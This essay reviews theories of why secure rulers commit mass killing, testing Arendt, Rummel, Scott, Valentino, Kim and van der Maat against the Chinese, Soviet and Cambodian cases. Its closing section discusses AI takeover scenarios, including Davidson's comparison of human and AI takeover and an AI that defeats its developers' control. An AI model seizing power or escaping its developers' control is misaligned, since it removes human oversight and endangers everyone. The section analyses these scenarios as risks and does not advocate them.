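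Too many things changed in China after 1978 for it to prove that a change in ideology ended the mass violence. Mao was dead, and several of his successors had been victims of his campaigns, including Deng, who had lost his posts twice. They tried to prevent any one person from holding so much power again. The country produced nearly twice as much grain in 1980 as in 1952, and better relations with the United States made an American attack less likely. Any of these changes might have prevented another famine or purge even if the party had kept its old doctrine. The 1981 resolution blames both a mistaken theory of class struggle and the concentration of power in one man, and the Chinese case alone cannot separate their effects.

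Mao revived class struggle in 1962 and held to it until he died, yet the famine never came back, as Liu and Wen point out. The mass killings had mostly stopped by 1971. For the next five years China had the same ruler and doctrine without mass death on the earlier scale, so Mao and his doctrine were not enough to cause it. The famine had also needed rigid grain quotas, and the later killings had needed absent police and frightened local rulers. Mao's beliefs still matter on this account because they led him to create those conditions, and leaders who had abandoned his beliefs had much less reason to create them again.

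## Explanations from Arendt to Valentino, 1951–2004

The first scholars to argue that secure rulers kill for reasons other than security were writing about Stalin and Hitler, with few documents to work from. The details of China's famine and Cambodia's prisons came out later, so they can be used to test the early theories against evidence those scholars had not seen.

### Arendt: terror after the opposition has gone

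In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who had fled Nazi Germany, argued that only Hitler after 1938 and Stalin after 1930 had achieved total domination. In her account, their secret police began by hunting real opponents, as the police do under any dictator, and finished that work by about 1930 in the Soviet Union and about 1935 in Germany. Both governments then enlarged the police and turned on a succession of "objective enemies", people whom official policy defined as enemies whatever they had done or wanted. The Soviet police went from the old ruling classes to the kulaks, then to Russians of Polish origin, then to Tatars, Volga Germans and returning prisoners of war. Finally they filled quotas with people chosen at random.

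Arendt's 1953 essay *Ideology and Terror*, which she added to the 1958 edition of *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, explains why a ruler with nothing to fear would commit mass violence. In her account, such rulers believe they are carrying out a law of history or nature that dooms certain classes or races to disappear, and they use terror to speed this up. Because the law is one of constant movement, the regime must always find new groups to eliminate. Arendt argued that security allows terror to become total, and that the killing would go on even if such a regime ruled all of humanity.

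Arendt's main evidence was the timing of Stalin's purges. In 1928 he still had powerful critics in the party and admitted to having "internal enemies", but he launched his great purges only after the party congress of 1934, where he said that there seemed to be no one left to fight. Her other evidence came mostly from defectors and, in later editions, from the Smolensk Archive, some 200,000 pages of regional party files that German and then American forces captured. Those files did not give the number of victims.

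Police records in the Soviet archives, which opened around 1991, list about 682,000 executions in 1937 and 1938. In July 1937 the leadership gave each region a quota of former kulaks and other suspects to shoot, about 76,000 in all. Regional police chiefs asked for more, as local officials in China did in 1951, and the operation eventually killed nearly 390,000 people. Separate operations against Poles and other minorities with ties abroad killed about 250,000. This supports Arendt's idea of objective enemies. It gives less support to her idea that the police came to choose victims at random, since they often worked from lists of people they had already marked. The files also give no sign that Stalin felt safe. His letters are full of references to spies and saboteurs, and the historian Oleg Khlevniuk argues that he feared the targeted groups would help an invader in the war he expected.

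Arendt thought China was different. In a preface written in the mid-1960s, she accepted an estimate of 15 million victims for the first years of communist rule, far more than the one to two million executions that historians now commonly estimate. After that, she wrote, China had seen no increase in terror and no category of objective enemies. She was right that executions had fallen. This counts against her own theory, because the party had already destroyed its organised opposition. She did not know that about 30 million people had died in the famine. She also missed the inherited class labels, which almost exactly fitted her definition of an objective enemy.

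Arendt's theory therefore explains the choice of victims in the Cultural Revolution better than it explains the timing. Village militias killed landlords' sons more than fifteen years after their families had lost everything. But she expected a secret police obedient to the leader to carry out the terror, and Mao had told the police to stand aside. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge left no interval between defeating the enemy and hunting new ones, and did both from the first week. They do fit her comparison of the totalitarian ruler to a man who keeps insulting another until everybody knows they are enemies, then kills him in supposed self-defence. The Khmer Rouge attacked the religion of the Cham and arrested the officers of the Eastern Zone, then treated the resulting revolts as proof of treason.

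### Brzezinski: the purge as a way of governing

In *The Permanent Purge* (1956), the political scientist Zbigniew Brzezinski asked why a stable one-party state kept purging its own officials. He reasoned that a government without elections, independent courts or a free press has no ordinary way to remove people who grow lazy or disloyal. Officials form cliques that protect their members and deceive the leaders. A purge breaks up the cliques, opens jobs to younger people and reminds everyone that they depend on the ruler. He therefore expected the need for purges to outlast the struggle for power. Arendt had also written about these promotions. Stalin boasted in 1939 that the party had promoted more than 500,000 young members to leading posts, and she thought people who owed their jobs to a predecessor's ruin defended the regime more fiercely.

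Brzezinski worked from Soviet newspapers, official speeches and interviews with refugees, which revealed more about party offices than about the places of execution. The archives have since confirmed that Stalin purged the elite deliberately, because he and his closest colleagues signed lists naming some 40,000 officials, officers and other prominent people. But they also show that the quota operations of 1937 and 1938 killed many times more people, mostly peasants, former convicts, priests and members of minorities, whose deaths opened few jobs for anyone.

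Brzezinski was also wrong to call the purge permanent. After Stalin died in 1953, his successors executed the police chief, Lavrenty Beria, and several of his associates, but then largely stopped killing one another. Leonid Brezhnev, who took power in 1964, left most officials in their posts for years. The leadership grew old and corrupt, as Brzezinski's reasoning would suggest, but the Soviet Union lasted until 1991 without another mass purge.

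Mao came closer to Brzezinski's theory than Stalin's heirs did, since he wanted regular upheavals to remove officials. But Brzezinski treats the purge as a way to keep the party organization working, and Mao let rebels wreck that organization in three months. Pol Pot's purges removed experienced commanders during a border war. Both leaders kept purging well after it had stopped being useful to their governments, so the need for discipline is not enough to explain the purges. Brzezinski's account helps explain the campaign against officials that followed Lushan, but it does not cover the Great Leap famine.

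### Rummel: the more power, the more killing

R. J. Rummel, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, counted killings by all governments rather than studying one or two regimes. In *Death by Government* (1994) he estimated that governments had murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987. He called such killing "democide", a term that covers genocide, massacres, executions, and deaths from forced labour and from famines he judged to be deliberate, but not deaths in battle. He ranked governments on a scale from liberal democracy to totalitarian rule and found that killing rose steeply with power. His explanation, as quoted in the religious magazine First Things, is that unchecked power lets an elite follow its whims, while divided power restrains it.

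Rummel collected published estimates for each government and chose a low, a high and a central figure. Critics such as the historian Tomislav Dulić, who examined Rummel's figures for Yugoslavia, objected that he gave too much weight to poor sources. Very high guesses also distort a central figure more than very low ones, because no estimate can fall below zero. If four sources give 1, 1.5, 2 and 10 million deaths, the midpoint between the lowest and the highest is 5.5 million, although three of the four estimates are 2 million or lower.

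Rummel's *New blog on the Democratic Peace* puts the Soviet death toll near 61 million and attributes perhaps 39 million of those deaths to forced labour and the journeys to the camps. According to the archives, only about 18 million people passed through the camps and labour colonies between 1930 and 1953, and fewer than two million died there. Some historians think the records omit several million more deaths, because camps released prisoners who were about to die, but even with those added, Rummel's figure for the camps is far too high.

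His figures for China depended on whether he judged deaths to be intentional. In 1994 he counted about 35 million murders by the communist government, leaving out the Great Leap famine because he thought it was unintended. In 2005 he read a new biography of Mao by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday, decided that the famine had been deliberate, and added 38 million deaths. This more than doubled China's total, although nobody had found any new victims. Estimates of the toll worldwide are still very uncertain. *Ideology and Mass Killing* (Leader Maynard, 2022) gives a range of 80 to 200 million deaths for all mass killings since 1900.

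Rummel's general rule holds up better than his numbers. Even on the lowest credible estimates, the governments of Stalin, Hitler, Mao and Pol Pot killed far more of their subjects than any liberal democracy has. But the rule explains little about timing. Between 1950 and 1976, the number of people dying rose and fell several times, while Mao's personal power changed much less. Most of the killing in the Cultural Revolution took place while Beijing's control over the provinces was weak and new local committees were trying to establish theirs. Most dictatorships have also never killed on this scale, so unlimited power seems to permit mass killing more than it causes it.

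### Krain: upheaval and the onset of killing

In a 1997 article, Matthew Krain asked whether the concentration of power in a government or recent upheaval, such as civil war, an unconstitutional change of government or decolonisation, better predicted when genocides and "politicides" (mass killings of political groups) would begin. He studied the years from 1948 to 1982, using a list of cases compiled by Barbara Harff and Ted Robert Gurr. Upheaval was the better predictor, and civil war was the most consistent one. Krain reasoned that upheaval gives rulers both enemies to fear and an opportunity to destroy them.

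This result seriously challenges the idea that security frees rulers to kill. It fits the executions in China in 1950 and 1951 and the first Khmer Rouge killings, which followed civil wars by months or days. It does not fit the Great Leap, which began during internal peace, but Harff and Gurr's list leaves out the famine, so that case could not affect his result.

The Cultural Revolution is harder to classify. China was in upheaval by the time most of the killing took place, but Mao had started the upheaval himself, from a position of strength. A statistical model that starts from upheaval can show that killing follows disorder, but it cannot explain why a ruler with little to fear, such as Mao, would create the disorder.

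### Scott: four conditions for a planned disaster

*Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist and anthropologist James C. Scott, is about a different kind of death toll, the one that results when a state tries to improve people's lives. Scott thought the worst disasters happened where four things came together:

- **Administrative simplification.** Officials reduce a complicated society to categories and figures that they can record and control, such as surnames, property registers or a single yield per hectare.
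- **Overconfident planning.** Leaders believe that science entitles them to redesign farming, cities or society as a whole. Scott called this "high modernism".
- **An authoritarian state.** The government is willing and able to force the design on people.
- **A weak society.** War, revolution or economic collapse has left nobody able to resist.

Simplification is harmless on its own, and governments need it to collect taxes and vaccinate children. Scott's main examples were Soviet collective farming and Tanzania's campaign of the 1970s, which moved at least five million people into planned villages. The campaign ignored what farmers knew about their own soil and rain, and this hurt production. But Tanzania's government was less ruthless than Stalin's and imported food, and there was no famine on the Soviet scale.

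Scott mentioned the Great Leap without studying it closely, but it fits his model well. The rigid grain quotas that Meng and colleagues later blamed for much of the famine were a simplification in his sense, because they assumed that the next year's harvest was known in advance. Close planting and deep ploughing were overconfident planning, and experienced farmers could have predicted the result. The party had the power to enforce both. It had also spent a decade destroying the landlords, temples and lineages that might have represented villagers, and after Lushan even its own officials stopped objecting.

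Scott's account fits China awkwardly in one respect. He argues that states simplify society so that they can see it, but China's government had a less accurate picture of the country in 1959 than in 1957. Officials at every level inflated the harvest, and simplification made the government easier to deceive because a single figure for a whole commune was easy to inflate.

Scott's four conditions were also present in China when no comparable disaster occurred. The party collectivised nearly all of the country's farms in 1955 and 1956 without a famine of this size, and after 1962 it was still authoritarian and society was still weak. The conditions show which countries are vulnerable to a disaster caused by state planning, but whether one happens may depend on something more particular, such as Mao's decision to punish the colleague who had warned him.

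The Cultural Revolution is largely outside Scott's theory. Mao had no design for the new society comparable to the communes, and he set out to break up the administration that would have had to impose one. Planners and experts were among the victims. The killers acted face to face and intended to kill, whereas Scott writes about harm that officials do while pursuing something else. His idea of simplification still explains how the killers found their victims, because the party's dossiers had sorted every family into a class years before.

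Cambodia fits Scott's explanation only in part. The Khmer Rouge set the same target of three tonnes of rice per hectare for mountain and plain, which is the kind of uniform plan Scott describes. But his high modernists admired cities, machines and trained experts, while the Khmer Rouge emptied the cities and distrusted anyone with an education. Failed plans also don't explain the torture of prisoners at S-21.

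### Valentino: killing as a policy

Benjamin Valentino, a political scientist, returned the focus to leaders' decisions in an article of 2000, a doctoral thesis and a book of 2004. In the thesis, *Final solutions*, Valentino (2001) rejected the idea that mass killing grows out of a society's hatreds or its system of government. Hatred and dictatorship are common, but mass killing is rare. He argued that a small group of political or military leaders usually starts it, often without active support from the rest of society, as a brutal means of reaching their most important goals or countering their most dangerous threats. He called this the strategic approach. In *The Strategic Versus the Neo-Ideological Model*, Palcu-Johnston (2023) judges that it has more academic support than its competitors.

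Valentino's *Final Solutions* sets its threshold for mass killing at 50,000 deaths within five years. Karas (2022), in *On Mass Killings Generally and Consolidative Mass Killings Specifically*, calls this threshold arbitrary, though many scholars have adopted it. Valentino sorts the cases by what the leaders want. In coercive mass killings, they use violence to make an enemy give in, as when an army kills villagers to stop them feeding guerrillas. In dispossessive mass killings, they want to take away what a large population has, as in ethnic expulsions, colonial land seizures and the communist cases.

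In his account of the communist cases, a small party decides to take the land, animals, trade and religion of millions of people, and to do it quickly. People resist by hiding grain, killing their livestock or refusing to work. Slowing down would mean giving up the transformation for which the leaders made the revolution. They cannot expel the resisters, who are most of the population and whose labour the plan needs. So they deport, starve or shoot enough people to make the others comply. When the policy produces shortages, leaders who are sure of their doctrine blame saboteurs and look for more enemies. Ieng Thirith reasoned this way after her tour of northwestern Cambodia.

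Killing of this kind is both instrumental and ideological. Leaders use violence as a means and would prefer obedience, but only an ideology could have given them a goal that sets them against so many people. The violence serves the new society rather than the leaders' hold on power, since they would have faced the same resistance even if nobody could have overthrown them. Readers have often confused these two aims. The Wilson Quarterly's review of *Final Solutions*, for example, summarises Valentino's theory as a rational choice by elites to gain or keep power in the face of threats. That describes some of his cases well, but his thesis lists the leaders' objectives separately from the threats to them, and in the communist cases the objectives are the main explanation.

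Most communist governments, including those of Cuba and Poland, never killed on this scale, so doctrine alone can't explain the killing. Valentino's explanation is broadly that these governments tried to change less of society, or changed it more slowly, and so met less resistance. Poland abandoned most of its collective farms in 1956, for example, and Cuba let several hundred thousand discontented people leave for the United States. Unlike Arendt's theory, his offers a reason why the same ideology led to mass killing in some countries and not in others.

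China partly contradicts Valentino's argument that dispossession leads to mass killing. Collectivisation took the land of more than 100 million households in 1955 and 1956, yet the party executed far fewer people then than in 1951. Valentino can reply that the earlier executions had already frightened people into giving way. If so, the killing should have ended by 1957. But the Great Leap Forward then took what peasants had left, including their cooking pots, and the worst deaths followed from grain quotas that met little organised resistance. Whether the famine counts as mass killing depends on how much intent the definition requires. Valentino's own estimates for the Soviet Union, China and Cambodia together run from 21 million to 70 million, and much of that range depends on the famine.

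The Cultural Revolution fits Valentino's theory worst. By 1966 there was hardly any private property left to take, and the landlords' children had nothing. Valentino also writes that mass killing is "rarely a popular enterprise in which neighbor turns against neighbor", but Su described neighbors killing neighbors in Guangdong and Guangxi. Local officials and militia commanders organised many of those killings, so Valentino's emphasis on small groups of leaders may still hold at the level of the county or commune. But those leaders were trying to secure their own positions, so their killings would not count as communist dispossession under his theory.

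Democratic Kampuchea is his strongest case. The Khmer Rouge abolished money, markets, private farming and family meals within a few years, faster than any other communist government, and a larger share of the population died there than anywhere else under communist rule.

### What nobody had tested by 2004

These theories mostly rest on cases that their authors chose because something terrible had happened. Arendt compared two regimes, Brzezinski studied one, and Scott looked for plans that had failed. Valentino did compare governments that committed mass killing with similar ones that had not, but he picked the comparisons himself. The Wilson Quarterly also complained that he had tilted the evidence towards a political explanation by including so many political killings. Nobody had compared every government over several decades to see whether revolutionary leaders killed more than others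 in the same circumstances.

In a 2003 statistical study, Harff found that leaders with an exclusionary ideology, one that justifies restricting or eliminating certain groups, were more likely to commit genocide or politicide. But she compared only countries that had already had an internal war or a collapse of government, so her results could not show how ideology affects rulers at peace.

Valentino's theory also left open why leaders see certain people as a danger. Karas asks how the victims can be threatening and yet unable to defend themselves. Palcu-Johnston lists a similar puzzle, the "domination-vulnerability paradox", among the weaknesses of the strategic approach. If the threat exists only in the leaders' ideology, a theory about rational means depends on beliefs it does not explain.

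No one had separated the kinds of danger a ruler can face, either. The upheavals Krain studied included civil wars and irregular changes of government, but a leader who is not in conflict with his people can still fear rivals within his own government. To test whether such fears drive mass killing, researchers such as Nam Kyu Kim and van der Maat would need records of coups, plots and purges for governments that had committed mass killings and for those that had not.

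## Statistical tests: ideology or rivalry at the top?

Two political scientists have since made such comparisons and reached different explanations. In *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing* (2016), Kim found that leaders who had come to power through a revolution were several times as likely as other leaders to begin a genocide or political mass killing, even after a decade in office. Van der Maat found that governments tended to begin mass killing after coups, failed coups or rumours of coups, and concluded that leaders kill to defeat their rivals. Neither tested the other's explanation, because Kim did not measure rivalry at the top and van der Maat did not measure revolution or ideology.

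### Revolutionary leaders

Kim took his revolutions from a list by the political scientist Jeff Colgan. To count as revolutionary, a leader must have led a movement that took power through armed force or mass protest. His government must also have made dramatic changes in at least three of seven areas: the choice and powers of the national leader, property, religion, the official ideology, the country's name and symbols, the standing of ethnic groups and women, and rule by a revolutionary council. Only a movement's senior leaders qualify, so Stalin counts but Khrushchev, who fought in the Red Army as a young man, does not.

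For the killings he used an updated version of Harff and Gurr's list. It covers cases in which a government's sustained policy killed a substantial part of an ethnic, religious or political group, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. His data cover 162 countries from 1955 to 2004, and his unit is the country-year, meaning one country in one year. Revolutionary leaders ruled for 839 country-years and began 17 mass killings, a rate of 2 per cent a year. Other leaders ruled for 5,694 and began 24, or 0.4 per cent. (Kim's text gives 18 for the revolutionaries in one place, but his tables and his own percentage fit 17.)

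Mass killing was unusual even among the 85 revolutionary leaders in the same data. They began 17 mass killings, so at least 68 of them, or 80 per cent, never began one. About half of the 85 held what Harff calls an exclusionary ideology. Even if that half began all 17 killings, about 60 per cent of those leaders never killed on this scale. The list leaves out the Great Leap famine and any mass killing that began before 1955, but a great many cases would have to be missing for mass killing to be the usual result of a revolution.

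A simple comparison of rates could mislead, because revolutions often happen in poor countries at war, where mass killing is more likely anyway. Kim therefore fitted an equation of this form:

log odds of a mass killing starting = β × revolutionary leader + γ × controls + constant

The controls include civil and foreign war in the previous year, income per person, the degree of democracy, recent changes of regime, ethnic diversity, the end of the Cold War and the time since the country's last mass killing. With these controls, β was 1.45, which multiplies the odds by about four. The yearly risk was 1.3 per cent under a revolutionary leader and 0.3 per cent under any other. Civil war raised it by a similar amount, from 0.3 to 1.7 per cent. Leaders who had seized power without a revolution, mostly through coups, were not clearly more dangerous than leaders who had taken office lawfully. Kim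 tried all 2,048 combinations of his controls, and β stayed positive and statistically significant in every one. Rivalry was not among the controls, however, so these checks cannot show whether it explains the result.

### Does the danger fade?

The disorder that follows a revolution does not fully explain the result, because the danger fades and then returns after the leader has settled in. The risk was high in the first three years, and no revolutionary leader in the data began a mass killing between roughly the fourth year and the ninth. But nine of the 17 killings began after the leader had been in power for ten to twenty years. Mao launched the Cultural Revolution in his seventeenth year in power.

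This is the best statistical evidence that secure revolutionary rulers kill, but it rests on only nine cases, and the estimates for single five-year periods are very imprecise. Time in office is also only a rough guide to how secure a ruler is. A man who has ruled for fifteen years has usually beaten his early rivals, but his colleagues may have started to think about who will succeed him.

The result also does not isolate the effect of ideology. Kim gives several reasons why revolutionaries might be more violent. They want to remake society. Cautious people seldom start revolutions, so those who win one tend to be comfortable with risk, and they have learned that violence works. They also command disciplined organisations, built during the struggle, that will carry out an order to kill. Kim says his data cannot show how much each one matters.

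His most direct evidence for ideology comes from splitting the revolutionaries into two groups. The odds for those with an exclusionary ideology were more than seven times those for a leader who had taken office lawfully. For the rest, the odds were less than twice as high, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But Harff's category includes "strict variants" of Marxism–Leninism, and a researcher who knows which communist governments killed may judge their doctrine stricter for that reason.

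### Five stages

Van der Maat observed that leaders often massacre an outside group and purge their own colleagues in the same years. This is puzzling because each is dangerous, and a prudent leader would deal with his colleagues first. He argues that leaders use the massacre to win the fight with their colleagues. He calls this "genocidal consolidation" and divides it into five overlapping stages.

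1. Rivalry at the top becomes dangerous. The leader cannot simply arrest a rival who commands troops, because the attempt may provoke a coup.
2. The leader raises a force that his rivals do not control, usually a militia of young and poor men, and lets them profit from attacking the outside group. Van der Maat's examples include the Red Guards and the adolescent peasants whom Pol Pot sent from the Southwest into other zones.
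3. The militia kills in public. Most people who disapprove keep quiet, and their silence looks like support. In Rwanda militias made Hutu passers-by join the crowd, and forced people who had sheltered Tutsi to kill them or die themselves.
4. The rival's supporters among officials and officers have to join in or object. Since the leader has not attacked their patron, they can change sides or stay neutral at little risk. In Rwanda the districts where the rival faction was strong held out at first, until militias that had finished elsewhere moved in.
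5. The leader purges the rival, who has nobody left to defend him.

If rivalry at the top drives mass killing, the killing should begin when rivalry is high, purges of powerful colleagues should follow, and leaders who kill should be safer from their own side than similar leaders who do not.

### Twelve cases

To test the first prediction, van der Maat examined non-democratic governments between 1950 and 2004, leaving out rich and very small countries. He counted only mass violence that killed at least 10,000 people a year. He excluded cases where a government killed civilians in areas with active guerrillas, since that violence has another purpose. Twelve onsets remained. Mao was responsible for three, in 1949, 1958 and 1966, and Pol Pot for one, in 1975. The others took place in Rwanda (1963 and 1994), Indonesia (1965), Nigeria (1966), Uganda (1971), Burundi (1972), Yugoslavia (1991) and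 Sudan (2002).

He counted coups, failed coups, and alleged or rumoured coups as signs of elite rivalry, and checked whether mass killing began soon afterwards. The table shows his figures beside Kim's.

| | Kim | van der Maat |
|---|---|---|
| Possible cause | Revolutionary leader | Coup, attempt or rumour |
| Country-years with it | 839 | 292 |
| Onsets | 17 | 6 |
| Rate | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Country-years without it | 5,694 | 2,272 |
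| Onsets | 24 | 6 |
| Rate | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Mass killing was thus about eight times as common after signs of rivalry. (Van der Maat's table gives 2,226 quiet years without an onset, but this must be a misprint, because his totals and percentages require 2,266.) If rivalry made no difference, we would expect one or two of the twelve onsets to follow a coup or a rumour of one. The chance of six or more would be roughly one in a thousand, assuming the twelve cases are independent.

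The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. If two of the six onsets after a coup or rumour belonged in the other column, the rate would be four times as high instead of eight. If two cases moved the other way, it would be more than fifteen times as high. Van der Maat's estimates with controls are also imprecise. For a large country with an active guerrilla war, such as Indonesia before 1998, he puts the yearly risk during elite rivalry at 5.6 per cent, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 18.4 per cent.

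He also estimated each leader's risk of a coup from how long the leader had been in office and whether he had recently purged junior officials. This measure also predicted the twelve onsets. Neither measure reliably predicted massacres in guerrilla wars, which fits his theory.

### Where the cases fit badly

In half of the twelve cases, the data show no coup or rumour of one beforehand. Van der Maat argues from the history that leaders in several of these countries were still competing bitterly, and he names the factions in Yugoslavia, Rwanda in 1963 and Sudan. He is probably right, but most dictatorships have factions if one looks closely enough, and historians look most closely at those that committed mass violence. He did not search the 2,266 quiet years for factions in the same way.

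The clearest cases also involve new and insecure rulers. In Uganda, Nigeria and Indonesia, the coup or attempted coup shortly before the killing brought the new ruler to power or gave him the chance to take it. Idi Amin, for example, overthrew Uganda's president in January 1971. These cases provide little evidence about a leader who has governed for ten years without a serious challenge.

By van der Maat's reasoning, a leader driven by his vision should act when he is most secure, as Mao did in 1958. Van der Maat describes the rivalry that preceded the Cultural Revolution and the killings in Cambodia, but he gives no comparable account for 1958, or for 1949, when the Chinese party's leaders were united.

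His figures also show that he cannot be explaining most of the famine deaths. He estimates that the twelve episodes together killed between eight and twelve million people, but the Great Leap famine alone killed about 30 million. The Leap is one of his twelve cases, so his total must leave out most of its dead. At best, the theory applies to the minority of victims whom officials beat to death or deliberately starved.

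The Cultural Revolution and Cambodia support his argument better. Mao was in open conflict with Liu Shaoqi in 1966, and Pol Pot had relied on five separate zone armies to win his war. But Liu had lost his power by August 1966, and nine tenths of the Cultural Revolution's deaths came after that.

Rivalry also often occurs without mass killing. In 286 of the 292 country-years with a coup or a rumour of one, no such killing followed. Van der Maat accepts this and calls for research into why some threatened leaders choose massacre while others start a war or find another way to survive. His later book has a chapter on Ivory Coast, which had both rivalry and ideology but no mass killing. The political scientist Scott Straus, whose work Kim cites, attributes the absence of mass killing there to the inclusive idea of the nation that Ivorian leaders had promoted.

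### Who gets purged, and who survives

The evidence on purges looks stronger at first. Van der Maat recorded a purge whenever a leader removed a named colleague who had armed supporters, such as a defence minister or a regional governor with troops. Leaders carried out such purges in 22 of the 44 country-years of mass killing outside guerrilla wars, compared with 130 of 998 other years (13 per cent). Violent personalities do not seem to explain this, because the same leaders purged powerful colleagues in only three of their 87 other years. Rivalry alone does not seem to explain it either, because purges took place in 23 per cent of the years when the risk of mass killing was high but none occurred.

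But the same numbers would appear if leaders were purging colleagues who had objected to the killing. Van der Maat counted only purges that came after the killing had started. Those purges could not have set off the killing, but they fit his theory and this alternative equally well.

The four occasions he lists on which Mao purged a powerful rival illustrate the problem. Only Liu Shaoqi, in 1966, was clearly a rival before he became a victim. Gao Gang fell in 1954, three years after the executions had peaked. Peng Dehuai was not competing with Mao for power in 1958, and became a target in 1959 because he criticised the Great Leap Forward. Lin Biao was Mao's chosen successor until shortly before his death in 1971, by which time most of the killing was over.

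For the third prediction, van der Maat compared the ten leaders behind the twelve onsets with 357 who had seemed about as likely to commit mass killing but had not. Those who killed were less likely to die by violence or go to prison within five years. They were no less likely to go into exile, and the fall in their risk of removal by their own side narrowly missed statistical significance. If leaders had killed out of zeal, with no thought for their safety, one would expect them to have faced greater risks than the leaders who did not kill.

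However, ten leaders are too few to support a strong conclusion. Of the 396 leaders he used for this comparison, at most 37 died by violence or went to prison, about one in eleven. At that rate, ten leaders picked at random would have a better than one in three chance of all escaping both fates, although the leaders most like the killers may have faced higher risks. The comparison also leaves out any leader whose rivals overthrew him before the killing reached 10,000 deaths. By Kim's count, about 40 per cent of revolutionary leaders lost office within five years, against about 70 per cent of other leaders, so Mao's survival may owe more to the kind of regime he had built than to the killing.

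Van der Maat has since become more confident. In 2020 he called his theory agnostic about ideology and suggested that rivalry and ideology might work together, and the *Genocidal Consolidation Web Appendix* describes elite ideology as outside the theory's scope. But *Elite Rivalry, Mass Killing and Genocide in Authoritarian Regimes* (van der Maat 2024) argues that mass killing is not ideological at all. *The Puzzle of Genocidal Democratization* (van der Maat and Holmes 2021) extended the work on rivalry to Myanmar, where the army began mass atrocities in Rakhine state during democratic reform. The case is useful because it comes from outside the original data, but one example cannot make up for the small numbers.

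The obvious next step is to put revolutionary leadership and elite rivalry into the same equation, but there are few cases. Dividing 12 or 17 onsets among revolutionary and other leaders, with and without rivals, would leave only a handful in each group, and moving one case to another group could change the result.

### Enemies that ideology creates

Kim and van der Maat both distinguish a ruler's beliefs from his need for safety. Leader Maynard, a lecturer in international politics at King's College London, thinks the debate has gone wrong by opposing the two. He rejects both the view that ideology gives committed killers their extreme goals and hatreds and the reply that most killers do not seem committed to any ideology and act from self-interest or social pressure. He calls his alternative "neo-ideological".

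In his account, ideology works mainly through ordinary ideas about security, including who the enemy is, how urgent the danger is and whether killing is a legitimate response. The killers need not hate their victims or dream of a perfect society. Some believe these ideas, while others repeat them because their colleagues do or to help their careers. His case studies include Stalin's repression and the Rwandan genocide, but also the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities, where democratic governments defended mass killing as a military necessity.

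Ideology may explain why perpetrators saw helpless people as threats. Chinese communist doctrine taught that defeated classes conspire in secret, so a landlord's son could seem harmless and still be considered a threat. A militia commander with a different doctrine would have seen him as just a poor farmer.

If Leader Maynard is right, it is often ambiguous whether a ruler is defending his position or remaking society. A ruler who kills imaginary plotters is trying to stay in power, but without the ideology he would not have feared them. Nuon Chea, Pol Pot's deputy, combined the two ideas in an interview answer that Kim quotes, saying that the Khmer Rouge had set out to transform the nature of society and had failed because enemy spies sabotaged them from the start.

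Van der Maat's evidence has the same ambiguity, because he counts alleged plots as signs of rivalry, and sometimes the ruler alleges them. In 1966, Mao's allies were warning of a coup. A doctrine that made Mao suspicious would therefore appear in the data as elite rivalry, and would seem to confirm a theory in which doctrine plays no role.

Leaders can also fear for the revolution itself, as Mao did when he worried about his successors. A guarantee of power for life would not reassure a leader who kills out of that fear.

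Leader Maynard's argument is harder to test than van der Maat's, because nearly every government that kills large numbers of people calls its victims dangerous, whether or not its leaders believe it. The best evidence comes from what leaders did in private. The Khmer Rouge leaders used confessions from the S-21 prison to choose whom to arrest, which would have made little sense if they had known the plots were invented. But belief in hidden enemies cannot be the whole cause, because Mao kept that belief until he died, and the mass killing had mostly stopped five years earlier.

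The Great Leap, the episode with by far the most deaths, fits the argument only in part. Mao did not need an enemy to set up the communes or raise the steel targets. Those plans came from ideology. Ideology also supplied a threat, which led to the hunt for hidden grain, but only after the plans had failed.

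## Would a ruler secured by AI still want to remake society by force?

Mao believed in hidden enemies until he died, but nobody can know whether he would have hunted them if he had been certain they could never harm him. People who write about the dangers of advanced AI now argue over the same question about an imagined ruler. He would have superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, so he would not need soldiers, officials or taxpayers. He would have no reason to kill out of fear, so whether he killed would depend on what else he wanted.

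### What kind of person takes power

In January 2025, Davidson asked whether it would be worse for a human or an AI to take over the world. He thinks today's AI systems are kinder and more honest than most people, because developers reward them for it in training, whereas evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness. But an average person would not try to take over the world. Anyone who did would probably be self-obsessed and have "dark triad" traits, which are narcissism, a readiness to manipulate others, and psychopathy. An AI that took over would have defeated its developers' attempts to control it, but it might still have learned some good values from them.

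This selection can matter a great deal even if cruel people are rare. Suppose one in a hundred of those who get the chance to seize power is cruel, and cruel people are twenty times as likely as others to take that chance. About 17 per cent of those who seized power would then be cruel. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

In what he calls a rough research note, Davidson leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover. One reader who commented on the note thought his arguments pointed the other way. Another objected that there is no good evidence of what a human with total power would do, because nobody has ever had it. Conquerors have treated some people well for practical reasons, and Hitler protected his inner circle partly because he needed their help. This critic thought Hitler might well have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity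 if he could have replaced anybody on Earth with beings he liked better.

A third reader replied that people whose physical needs are met mostly want others to feel or act in a certain way towards them, so a ruler who wants to be loved, or even feared, needs living people. The critic was not reassured, because a ruler who wants everybody to cower is still dangerous to live under, and he might find AI companions just as satisfying as living people.

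Mao and Pol Pot only partly fit Davidson's description. Both betrayed colleagues, and the interrogators at S-21 were cruel. But a taste for cruelty doesn't explain why Pol Pot demanded three tonnes of rice from every hectare, or why Mao defended the communes while the peasants he claimed to serve were starving in them. Both men thought their plans were right, and Davidson says little about rulers who do harm because they believe in their plans.

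### The believer with nothing to fear

Other writers on AI risk have made belief central to their argument. They define ideological fanaticism by three traits that reinforce one another. The fanatic is certain that he has found the truth, usually in a text, a leader or a party, and he thinks doubt is wicked. One of their examples is a Khmer Rouge slogan that the Organisation could not make mistakes. The fanatic also divides humanity into good and evil, and he will use any means to make the good side win. The worst results require all three traits, since someone with vile beliefs may change his mind if he is open to evidence, and someone full of hatred does less damage if he refuses to use violence.

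They then argue that a ruler's ultimate values will matter more as technology improves. Disease, accidents and blunders still kill far more people than malice does. If technology steadily removes those causes, a growing share of the remaining harm will be intentional. Obedient AI would also let a small group do enormous damage without first capturing a state and persuading its officials to cooperate. A ruler who had hurt people only to take their land or keep them quiet would then have no reason to go on, but one who believed that certain people deserved to suffer or had to disappear would still have a reason, and nobody would be able to stop him.

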